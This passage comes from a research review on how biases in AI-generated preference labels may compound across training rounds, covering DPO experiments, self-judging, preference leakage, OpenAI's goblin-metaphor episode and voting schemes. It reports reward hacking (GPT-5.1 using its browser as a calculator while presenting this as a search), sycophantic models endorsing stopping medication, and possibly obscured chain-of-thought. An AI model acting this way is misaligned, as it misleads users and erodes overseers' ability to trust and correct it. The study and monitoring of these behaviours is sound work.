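where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ the latest one. With a restart, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\pi_0$, and each round multiplies the latest model's departure from the original, in log-odds, by $1/\beta$. Roe and colleagues used values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4, so the multiplier would be at least 2.5, and traits should have grown even with restarts.

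The biases mostly didn't grow over the rounds, probably because training stopped far short of the optimum. In the main experiments, each round after the first used 40 to 160 pairs, and the model saw each pair once. Restarting may therefore protect less against bias growth in a pipeline that trains longer on more data. The exception with 600 pairs is weak evidence for this, though its early plateau does not fit the formula.

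Continuing from the latest checkpoint is not enough to make the bias grow, since Roe and colleagues also ran document training without restarts and found no growth. In document training a model only copies its predecessor, whereas DPO also pushes it away from the original model's responses, and that push can repeat every round. In Magistrali and colleagues' second round, by contrast, the bias grew under fine-tuning and shrank under DPO, but there a separate labeler ranked the responses.

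### Coherence, and the absence of a labeler

The text usually got worse as a trait grew. The "lucky" model with a nearly perfect trait score mostly wrote strings of emojis, and "hopeless" models repeated apologies or echoed the question. Under DPO, GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores mostly stayed high, but its sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, since a model that writes nonsense has little use.

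The deterrent would work less well against a moral bias, because advice to wait, or to leave the injured deer alone, can be fluent however often a model gives it. Some of the sycophantic models already came close to this, supporting dangerous plans such as stopping medication in repetitive but grammatical prose.

No labeler judged any responses in these experiments, which is a more serious limit on what they show about AI feedback. In the DPO runs, a fixed rule made the latest model's response win every comparison after the first round, whatever it contained. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who consistently prefer newer outputs. A real labeler might prefer the older response, and might do so more often as the trait becomes extreme. The runs therefore show what happens when the trait wins in every round, but not whether a biased labeler would keep choosing it.

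### Loops with a real scorer

Experiments from 2024 had already used a scorer in the training loop, but they tracked a bias toward long responses. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds of DPO. The first round used existing rankings. In the next two, the latest model wrote two responses to each prompt and a fixed reward model chose the winner. The researchers reset the reference policy every round.

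By the third round, the trained model's average response was about three times as long as GPT-4's and four times as long as the starting model's. The trained model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but 45.5% after a correction for length. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues added a length penalty from the second round on, responses stayed at about GPT-4's length, and the corrected win rate rose to 50.5%.

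This matches the theoretical prediction for a fixed scorer and a moving reference, in which the policy's bias grows even though the scorer stays the same. But the experiment did not measure how strongly the reward model preferred the longer of two equally good responses, so some of the growth in length could reflect fuller answers. The remedy also depended on knowing the bias in advance and being able to measure it. A program can measure length by counting words, but detecting a bias towards inaction requires another judgment, and the judge may have the same bias.

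In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did not use an outside scorer. They started with a DPO-trained model and scored each new response with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$, which is high if the last round of training made the response more likely. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest scores became the winner and the loser. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues warn that such a bias grows from round to round, because each round reinforces the long responses that won in the previous one. They subtracted a length penalty from the score, chosen so that winners and losers had nearly the same average length.

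The formula shows how a bias could outlast the labeler that caused it. If training used the scores themselves as rewards, with the same $\beta$, and reached the optimum, each round would repeat the previous round's shift in log-odds. For example, if the original labeler shifted the policy's log-odds by 0.2 towards inaction, the policy would shift itself by another 0.2 in every later round. The actual method keeps only the best and worst of 16 responses, so the real shift could be larger or smaller.

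The gains in quality did not last as long. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. They also tested having the model judge its own responses through a written prompt. With Zephyr, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 15.4% in the first round and fell to 14.1% in the second. With a version of Llama 3, it rose in both rounds, from 18.2% to 20.3% and then 21.8%.

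### Recent policies that judge themselves

Later work has found that self-judging can improve average quality. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgments as from those of a 30-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. Meta-Rewarding trains one model to write responses, judge them and then judge its own judgments. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way agreed more with GPT-4 and human evaluators than one trained with ordinary self-rewarding, though the improvement slowed in later rounds. Both results concern average quality, so neither rules out a growing bias.

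When a question has a known answer, researchers can measure the judge's error directly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts on answers to school mathematics problems, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%, so the gap widened from about 52 to 74 percentage points.

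Models from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers, and a strict panel of judges from three families still passed 55% of them. The policy had learned to produce errors that language models in general accept, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. This is the clearest case of an error growing in a loop where a model judges its own work, although the error is unrelated to how the questions were worded.

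Zhou also points out that the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 5 points, so the gap can be largest for weak models on hard problems. This limit can't be calculated for disputed moral questions, because they have no agreed answers.

### Bias that travels through generated text

A later model can also pick up a bias by training on an earlier model's text, without any preference labels. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied this with short professional biographies and a small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions, and then ran five rounds of training on biographies it had generated. After each round, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between two professions for each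 one.

Their main measure, the equal-opportunity gap, reflects how much more often the model identifies a profession correctly for one gender than for the other. It was 10.3 before any of this training and 13.2 after training on the human-written biographies. The researchers generated new biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by showing the model three complete examples. In some runs they continued training from the latest model, and in others they restarted each round from an earlier one.

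| Round | Continued training, opening tokens | Continued training, full examples | Restarted training, opening tokens | Restarted training, full examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four versions, but in later rounds it changed differently from version to version. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger and steadier with continued training. The figures support this only for biographies generated from opening tokens. With full examples, the continued run ended almost where it began, while the restarted run ended more than 5 points higher. Changes of 3 or 4 points between neighbouring rounds also make small trends hard to trust.

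In that continued run, the gap between men and women may have shrunk because the model got worse at identifying everyone's profession, not because it became fairer. Its accuracy at choosing professions dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025), the direction of change depended on the initial human-written text. The team ran chains of 20 generations, each with a fresh model of 1 to 2 billion parameters and some new human text added to a growing pool. In 1,600 chains built from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia texts, the quality and variety of the generated text declined more when the human text had a varied vocabulary, and less when it covered varied meanings or was of higher quality. Text from one website had little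 effect on what the models later wrote in the style of another.

Kovač and colleagues tested political bias with tweets by US senators, varying the share from the left. Strong leans in either direction shrank over the generations, while a moderate lean to the left grew and a moderate lean to the right reversed. All of these changes could come from a pull towards a single point slightly left of centre, much as Griffiths and Kalish's chains drift towards the learners' own leaning. A study that began only with left-wing text would therefore have found the bias growing or shrinking depending on how strong it was at the start.

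These experiments bear only indirectly on AI feedback, because each model was trained to imitate the previous model's text and no labeler chose the better of two texts. A framing bias in preference labels could enter such a chain only by first changing what a policy wrote.

### From a biased policy to a biased labeler

No known experiment has trained a policy on labels with a framing bias and then used that policy as a labeler. The nearest evidence concerns labelers that favour the outputs of related models and judges trained on another model's judgments.

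Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models compare the students. For each pair of judges, their leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20%. The score averages this figure over the two students.

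With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing. Much of the preference seems to have come from style. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

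Training on a model's preference labels produced much less leakage than training on its text. In one version, Li and colleagues first trained the student on human-written data and then used DPO on each model's choices between two responses. The leakage score averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on the other. The 2.7% is only slightly above the scores of the pair with no apparent leakage in the main experiment, which were between −1.5% and 2.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower average to DPO, but the students also received different information, since one group copied thousands of complete answers and the other learned only which of two responses the model preferred.

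The preference also survived another generation of training on text. A trained Mistral model wrote answers for a new Mistral student, and the original judges still favoured their own line of students, with a leakage score of 19.3% or 22.3% depending on the prompts. The first-generation score was 23.6%, so the preference seems to have persisted without growing. The result shows that a labeler may favour models trained directly or indirectly on its own outputs, but the students never judged anything, so it is still unknown whether they would judge as the labeler does.

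Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B to act as a judge, using preference labels and written feedback from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then tested both judges on pairs where GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad response and another model had written a better one. With one training dataset, the judge trained on GPT-4's judgments chose the better response 18% of the time, compared with 27% for the judge trained on GPT-3.5's. With another training dataset, the figures were 25% and 31%. However, the judge trained on GPT-4's judgments was slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons.

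A judge can therefore learn its teacher's preference for the teacher's own style, but it may not learn this mainly from the labels. Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the training using only pairs on which both teachers had chosen the same winner, so the two judges learned from identical labels but different feedback. The gap remained, at 18% against 23% with the first dataset and 25% against 32% with the second. Preference training usually uses the labels without the explanations, so it might pass on less of this bias. The result may also differ for a policy, which learns to write rather than to judge.

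A direct experiment could reuse the three policies proposed earlier, trained on "approve" labels, "oppose" labels and human labels. Each policy would label new pairs of replies, under both questions and with the replies in both orders. The researchers would record how often each policy chose the reply that recommended inaction, and how much that share changed with the verb. They would also test the original model as a labeler before any training, to separate the bias it already had from the bias that training added.

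The effect could be small. Suppose a labeler that leans 10 points towards inaction produces a policy that leans only 3 points that way when used as a judge. If two judges each labeled a separate set of pairs and chose each reply about half the time, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would take about 4,400 pairs per judge. Giving both judges the same pairs would probably reduce the number of pairs needed, but the researchers would still need several training runs per condition.

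The experiment should include some labelers biased towards acceptance and others biased towards rejection, because judges may not pick up both biases equally. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a labeler that judged answers to questions about videos, with worked examples in its prompt. Examples with mostly positive verdicts raised its acceptance rate by about 27 points on one dataset and 16 on the other, while an equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. The study involved no training, but a policy trained on skewed labels could show a similar asymmetry.

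Researchers could estimate whether the bias would compound from a single round of training. They could train policies with labelers whose biases were 0, 10 and 20 points, then plot each policy's bias as a judge against its labeler's bias. The slope of the line estimates $\lambda$, the share of the bias that passes to the next labeler, and a slope clearly above 1 would predict compounding. The intercept estimates $c$, the bias that training adds by itself.

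A longer run could then test the prediction by comparing two arrangements that *What Is Missing* (2026) describes for a model that critiques its own outputs. A fixed judge stays frozen at the reference policy, while a moving judge changes along with the policy. Researchers would run both with the same dilemmas and wording. If the policy's bias grew only with the moving judge, that would suggest each labeler inherits bias from the one before. If it grew equally with both, repeated training on the original bias would be enough to explain the growth.

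## A recorded case in deployed models: OpenAI's creature metaphors

Most of the experiments so far used small models and biases that researchers had planted. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how a bias arose by accident in ChatGPT and lasted through several releases. Its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company was checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common either word was before the launch. The rise did not worry the company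 much at the time.

The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and this time the investigators found that they were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

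The prompt alone could explain some of this. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher. Because the comparison held the task fixed, it measured the kind of difference that affects training.

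OpenAI does not report how large the difference was, and it describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high". The case therefore doesn't show that a tiny scoring preference is enough to cause such a habit. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the kind of joke they tend to appear in, and either preference would have taught the policy to use the words.

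### From one personality to the next model

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But when it tracked creature words during training, their frequency increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. As an invented example, suppose the words start at 100 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and 1 per 10,000 without it. If training doubles the first figure to 200, the second rises to nearly 2. For rare words, equal proportional growth is also a nearly equal shift in log-odds. Training seems to have made the words more likely by about the same factor with or without the prompt, instead of teaching the model to use them mainly in Nerdy conversations.

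The habit then got into the training data because OpenAI used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This made the model even more likely to use creature words. OpenAI routinely fine-tunes on responses from "humans or existing models", according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

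Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5 launched without that personality, yet mentions rose again, above GPT-5.4's level.

This could be a bias compounding through reused text, or OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 with the same faulty reward, since training started before the company had found the cause. In the succession formula, text from the earlier model would contribute to the inherited share, $\lambda$, and a reward still in place would contribute to the fresh bias, $c$. OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples or without the reward, either of which would help separate the two explanations. In the controlled experiments on reused outputs, traits mostly persisted or faded under imitation alone, which gives some reason to suspect that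 the reward was still contributing.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant to the user's query. Users discovered the instruction after GPT-5.5's release, and their interest seems to have prompted OpenAI's explanation, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

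The instruction suppressed the habit in one product without removing it from the model. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature metaphors. The data filter acts on the training data itself, but it catches only the words that investigators have listed. If the reward favoured whimsical comparisons in general, other such comparisons could have stayed in the data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* of a related problem, in which correcting a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for length, redirects training towards a correlated bias.

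OpenAI could avoid much of that risk by discarding the reward altogether, because it no longer offered the personality the reward was for. A developer whose labeler has a framing bias usually can't discard the labeler, because it needs the labeler's other judgments. The developer has to correct the bias while keeping those judgments.

### How close this comes to a biased labeler

OpenAI does not specify whether the Nerdy reward came from a language model with a written rubric, a trained reward model or something else. Even if it came from a prompted model, OpenAI's account does not show that the prompt's wording caused the preference for creature words. To test that, OpenAI would have to score the same outputs again under a reworded prompt with the same meaning and see whether the scoring advantage for creature words changed.

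The bias was also stylistic, and almost any reader would recognise the words as out of place. It reached later models through reused text, and perhaps through a reward that stayed in use. The case provides evidence from a major commercial system that a scoring preference can change a policy, spread beyond the conditions in which it was rewarded and outlast the feature it was meant for. It does not show that a policy with a learned bias becomes a labeler with the same bias, because OpenAI does not describe GPT-5.4 judging responses for GPT-5.5.

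*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five contemporary reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy. Reward models also scored text higher or lower depending on how closely it resembled the writing of particular language models. A reward model that favours an earlier model's style might also favour its verbal habits, which would give those habits a second way into the next model.

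### Other habits in deployed models

GPT-5.1 also introduced a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The company classes this as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer intended. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. The rate had been highest in GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

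The habit lasted through three releases, though its rate fell sharply and then tripled. Williams and colleagues do not show how it carried over. Reused outputs could explain it, but so could a flaw in the rewards that affected each model separately. The rates also varied while a single model was in use, partly because OpenAI updated system prompts, so the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is weak evidence of compounding.

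OpenAI was already looking for this habit but underestimated how often it would occur. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write new final responses, and counted the cases of misbehaviour. The test predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the rate later seen in the live product. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had taken an early version of the test as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely.

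A policy can also become more sensitive to how a prompt is written from one release to the next. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test that asks models about images the testers have removed. When the prompt allowed a flexible answer, GPT-5.1 Thinking attempted one 34.1% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 54%. When the prompt set strict requirements, such as giving only an integer, GPT-5.1's rate hardly changed, at 34.3%, but GPT-5.2's rose to 88.8%. A strict format leaves no room to say that the image is missing, so it is not a frame in the sense used here, and OpenAI attributes the result to stricter instruction following. Between the two releases, however, the overall rate of deception in real traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

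The best-known failure of this kind came from human feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to reverse the update three days after completing the rollout. The ratings did not come from AI labelers and OpenAI describes no spread to a later model, so the episode is evidence about how a biased reward gets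 past testing, not about whether later models inherit the bias.

At Anthropic, a training fault accidentally put pressure on models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* includes a warning that future models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if Anthropic started their training with reasoning from these models. That would be another bias carried by reused text, but the warning describes a possibility, not an observed case. More first-hand reports may follow. Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, describes a framework that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for publishing misaligned behaviour soon after it appears, even before the company has explained it.

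### Noticing a goblin and noticing a moral lean

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric. People noticed the goblins because the word is strange in, for example, an answer about software, and seeing it a second time suggests a pattern. But advice to leave the injured deer alone is a normal answer to a hard question, and a reader can't tell whether the same model would have given it less often a year earlier.

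Once someone suspects a problem, a change in the use of an odd word is also much easier to measure than a change in advice. If a creature word appears in 1 of every 10,000 responses and becomes 175% more common, detecting the change with 80% power would take roughly 100,000 responses from each model, but a computer can search that many for a word almost instantly. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in advice to leave injured animals alone would take only about 1,600 responses per model. But the two sets of responses would have to address comparable dilemmas, and a person or a model would have to read each one and decide which choice it favored.

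Broad audits can miss a moral bias because they are designed to find other things. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from March 2026 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none, even though OpenAI had noticed more creature words in the same model. Overusing words like "goblin" is hardly misalignment, so this result is not a failure of the audit. But the 20 categories they tracked, which include harassment, fabricated facts and false claims about tools, also don't cover a tendency to favour one side of a moral question.

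OpenAI also has AI judges search past conversations for signs that a user's sentiment has worsened, then consider whether something ChatGPT did was responsible. This could detect an irritating verbal habit, but it is less likely to detect a framing bias, because a user who asks about the deer once never sees the answer that the other wording would have produced.

The graders used for this monitoring can also have framing biases. For each category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues fixed a grader's prompt before a model's release and used the same prompt on live conversations afterwards, so that a change in the prompt's wording could not be mistaken for a change in the model. But any bias from the wording affects both the forecast and the live rate, so the strong correlation between them (0.91 on a log scale) cannot be used to detect it. They describe the graders as validated but possibly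 imperfect, and report no test with reworded prompts. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI notes that GPT-4o's ratings of harmful stereotypes were consistent with human ratings, but that consistency may not hold if the grader's prompt is reworded.

A rewording test would need only an equivalent version of each prompt and a second pass over the same conversations. The test would matter most for rare behaviours. If the new wording made a grader wrongly flag 0.05% of ordinary responses, it would add 50 false cases per 100,000 responses, more than the rate of calculator hacking measured in GPT-5.4.

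## Whether repeated votes and varied prompts remove a wording bias

A developer who worries that a labeler is sensitive to wording can question it more than once. In self-consistency voting, the labeler answers the same question several times and its majority answer becomes the label. In prompt ensembling, the labeler answers differently worded versions of the question and the developer combines the answers. Voting reduces random error, which varies from one answer to the next, but it doesn't remove a framing bias, which pushes every answer to the same prompt in the same direction.

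### Majority votes

Suppose the two replies about the injured deer are equally good, so an unbiased labeler would pick each half the time. A labeler that leans towards the word "no" might pick the reply against killing the deer 60% of the time under the "approve" question. If each answer is an independent draw with probability $p$, the probability that this reply wins a majority of $n$ votes, for odd $n$, is

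$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With five votes, the reply can win 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0. Those results have probabilities of 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, or about 68% in total. Under the "oppose" question the same lean favours the other reply, and the figures reverse:

| Votes per pair | Majority against killing, "approve" | Majority against killing, "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
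| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Majority voting widens the gap between the two frames from 20 points to more than 36 with five votes and almost 70 with 25. A soft label stays at 60% however many answers the developer averages. A single vote per pair also doesn't amplify the bias overall, because about 60% of the labels across many such pairs will favour leaving the deer alone. Majority voting raises that share, so a reward model that fits the labels would learn a reward gap of 0.77 from majorities of five and 1.70 from majorities of 25, compared with 0.41 from single votes.

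Voting can also make a bias grow over rounds when it would otherwise fade. On nearly tied pairs, five votes multiply a small lean by about 1.9, and 25 votes multiply it by about 4. Suppose the next labeler inherits 30% of the lean in the labels, so $\lambda$ is 0.3 without voting. If that share stays the same with voting, $\lambda$ rises to about 0.56 with five votes and 1.2 with 25. The bias grows only in the 25-vote case, because $\lambda$ is above 1.

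On clear cases, voting has the opposite effect. If a change of wording raises the labeler's probability of choosing a reply from 85% to 90%, the probability that a majority of five votes chooses it rises from 97% to 99%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 2. Five votes widen small gaps only where the labeler's probability is between about 24% and 76%. Voting also improves accuracy: a labeler that picks the better reply 70% of the time, with random errors, picks it 84% of the time by majority of five. A developer who checks voting on clear cases could therefore see both accuracy and consistency improve while the bias on contested dilemmas gets worse.

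In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested a form of self-consistency that uses averages instead of votes. PaLM 2 Large wrote 4 or 16 separate explanations of which summary was better, and the researchers averaged the preference probabilities it gave after each one. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% with a single explanation at temperature 0, where the model always writes its most probable text, to 76.2% with 16 explanations at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% with 16 at temperature 1.0. Using 4 explanations instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points.

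Lee and colleagues suspect that the added randomness made the explanations worse. In one example, at a temperature of 1.0, the model credited the wrong summary with mentioning a diagnosis. But they report no result for a single explanation at the higher temperatures, so averaging may have offset some of the harm. The experiment shows that combining higher temperatures with averaging did not help PaLM 2, but it does not show what averaging does by itself.

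Newer labelers seem to benefit from a few repeated votes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that majority voting improved models' checks of work against written criteria, but that the gains levelled off within three to five votes. This is roughly the pattern to expect if a few votes remove most of the random error and leave the systematic error.

### Mirrored questions

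Asking both "approve" and "oppose" addresses the bias more directly. In the example above, the labeler picks the reply against killing 60% of the time under one question and 40% under the other, which averages to the unbiased answer of 50%. The developer only needs to know that the bias reverses when the question does, not which way the labeler is biased.

Averaging across wordings does not remove a bias that stays the same when the wording is reversed. Suppose the labeler also prefers inaction under every wording, so that it chooses inaction 70% of the time under one wording and 50% under the other. The average is 60%. Averaging cancels the 10 points that came from the word "no", but the 10 points from the preference for inaction remain.

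Averaging over paraphrases reduces a slant only if the wordings push in opposite directions. A developer might ask whether the labeler approves of the killing, supports it or is in favour of it. In all three versions, "no" counts against the killing. If the labeler picks the reply against it 62%, 60% and 58% of the time, the average is 60%. Averaging smooths out the small differences between verbs but leaves the whole 10-point slant, and adding twenty more verbs of the same kind would not change that.

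How the developer combines the answers also matters. If three of five votes ask about "approve" and two about "oppose", the "approve" question still gets more weight, and in the 60–40 example the majority goes against killing 54% of the time. Averaging probabilities can also understate a real preference. Under the formula that Huang fitted to yes–no answers, a labeler with a mild preference for one reply might choose it 88% of the time under a favourable frame and 50% under an unfavourable one. The average is 69%, but the formula gives 73% when there is no frame. Averaging the log-odds gives exactly 73%, provided the two frames shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions.

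Pipelines already vary the prompt by showing the labeler the two responses in both orders. When PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the responses were swapped, it chose the first 94% of the time, while the smallest PaLM 2 model chose the second 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues averaged the labels over both orders, which works whichever position a model favors, but they didn't train a policy on unaveraged labels for comparison.

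In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested a stricter rule on five labelers. A verdict counted only if the labeler gave it with the responses in both orders, and otherwise the pair became a tie. On 400 ordinary chatbot comparisons, the rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On 200 comparisons designed to make the worse response look attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Much of this loss comes from the scoring, which counted every tie as an error because one response was always better. In training, a developer could drop the tied pairs.

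Dropping ties can discard many verdicts. With the plain swap, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts became ties. A prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning and separate scores on several criteria cut this to 12.5%.

Applied to mirrored questions, the strict rule can also strengthen a bias. If the two answers are independent, the labeler that picks the reply against killing 70% of the time under "approve" and 50% under "oppose" will pick that reply both times in 35% of cases and the reply in favour both times in 15%. The developer discards the other half of the pairs, so 70% of the remaining labels are against killing, compared with 60% from simple averaging. For the labeler whose lean reverses completely, at 60% and 40%, the remaining labels split evenly.

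Mirroring doubles the number of calls, although it may change few labels. In tests by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on about 6% of mirrored items. Assigning each pair one of the two questions at random avoids the extra calls. The reward model isn't given the question, so over many similar pairs it learns something close to the average of the labels from both questions. Each label is still biased, but the two questions bias labels in opposite directions, and these biases largely cancel in training.

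### Mixed principles and balanced examples

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early use of AI feedback, Anthropic varied the written principle in the labeling prompt. A language model answered a multiple-choice question, based on one of the principles, about which of two responses was less harmful. Its choices trained a preference model, which then supplied rewards for the policy. The paper reports that using several principles made the preference model "notably more robust" than using the same one for every label.

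Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing a trained policy. However, the researchers describe a qualitative improvement in the preference model, not a measured difference between two policies. Principles also differ in the criteria they set for the labeler, so mixing them changes more than the wording. Mixing principles that all favour caution would still produce cautious labels.

Worked examples in the labeler's prompt can also bias its decisions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, a labeler shown mostly positive examples accepted more answers than people did. People accepted 56.5% of a sample of 200 answers from one of the paper's two video datasets and 63.5% of a sample from the other. The labeler, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accepted 86.0% and 83.0% when three of the four examples in its prompt were acceptances. With two acceptances and two rejections, its rates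 stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rates.

Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but single verdicts were still unreliable. The labeler's agreement with people was between 0.17 and 0.36 across the conditions tested, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The evidence for the effect of balance is also limited, because it comes mainly from one acceptance-heavy set of examples, and that set had a different mix of question types from the others.

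The researchers also recommend averaging over several random draws of examples. With one worked example in the prompt, the score on the first dataset ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example they drew. The example also went to the model that wrote the answers, so not all of this variation came from the labeler. In their first draw, adding an example raised the score by 16 points, but the average rise over five draws was 6 points, which chance could explain. Averaging helps here because the draws differ at random. If every draw contained three acceptances for each rejection, the average would be as inflated as the individual scores.

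### Panels of different models

In the tests by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, the Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the OpenAI models towards "no", so a panel of labelers with both might cancel part of the bias without any change of wording.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared single labelers with every possible panel of three. Ten reasoning models rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 sentences each, using four rating scales and three levels of detail in the prompt. The researchers defined bias as the difference between a labeler's average rating and the average human rating.

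| What differs within the group | Cut in sentiment bias | Cut in toxicity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model, and possibly prompt and scale | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Varying only the prompt's level of detail helped less than varying only the model. Most of the benefit came from the second labeler, and labelers beyond the third added little.

These percentages correspond to small changes. On a scale from 1 to 7, a single labeler's average bias was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so the best groups removed about 0.03 and 0.06 points. More importantly, the study measured the overall shift in a labeler's ratings, which cancels when training compares two responses. The study is good evidence that different models' biases can offset one another, but it doesn't show that panels correct the part of a framing bias that affects the trained policy.

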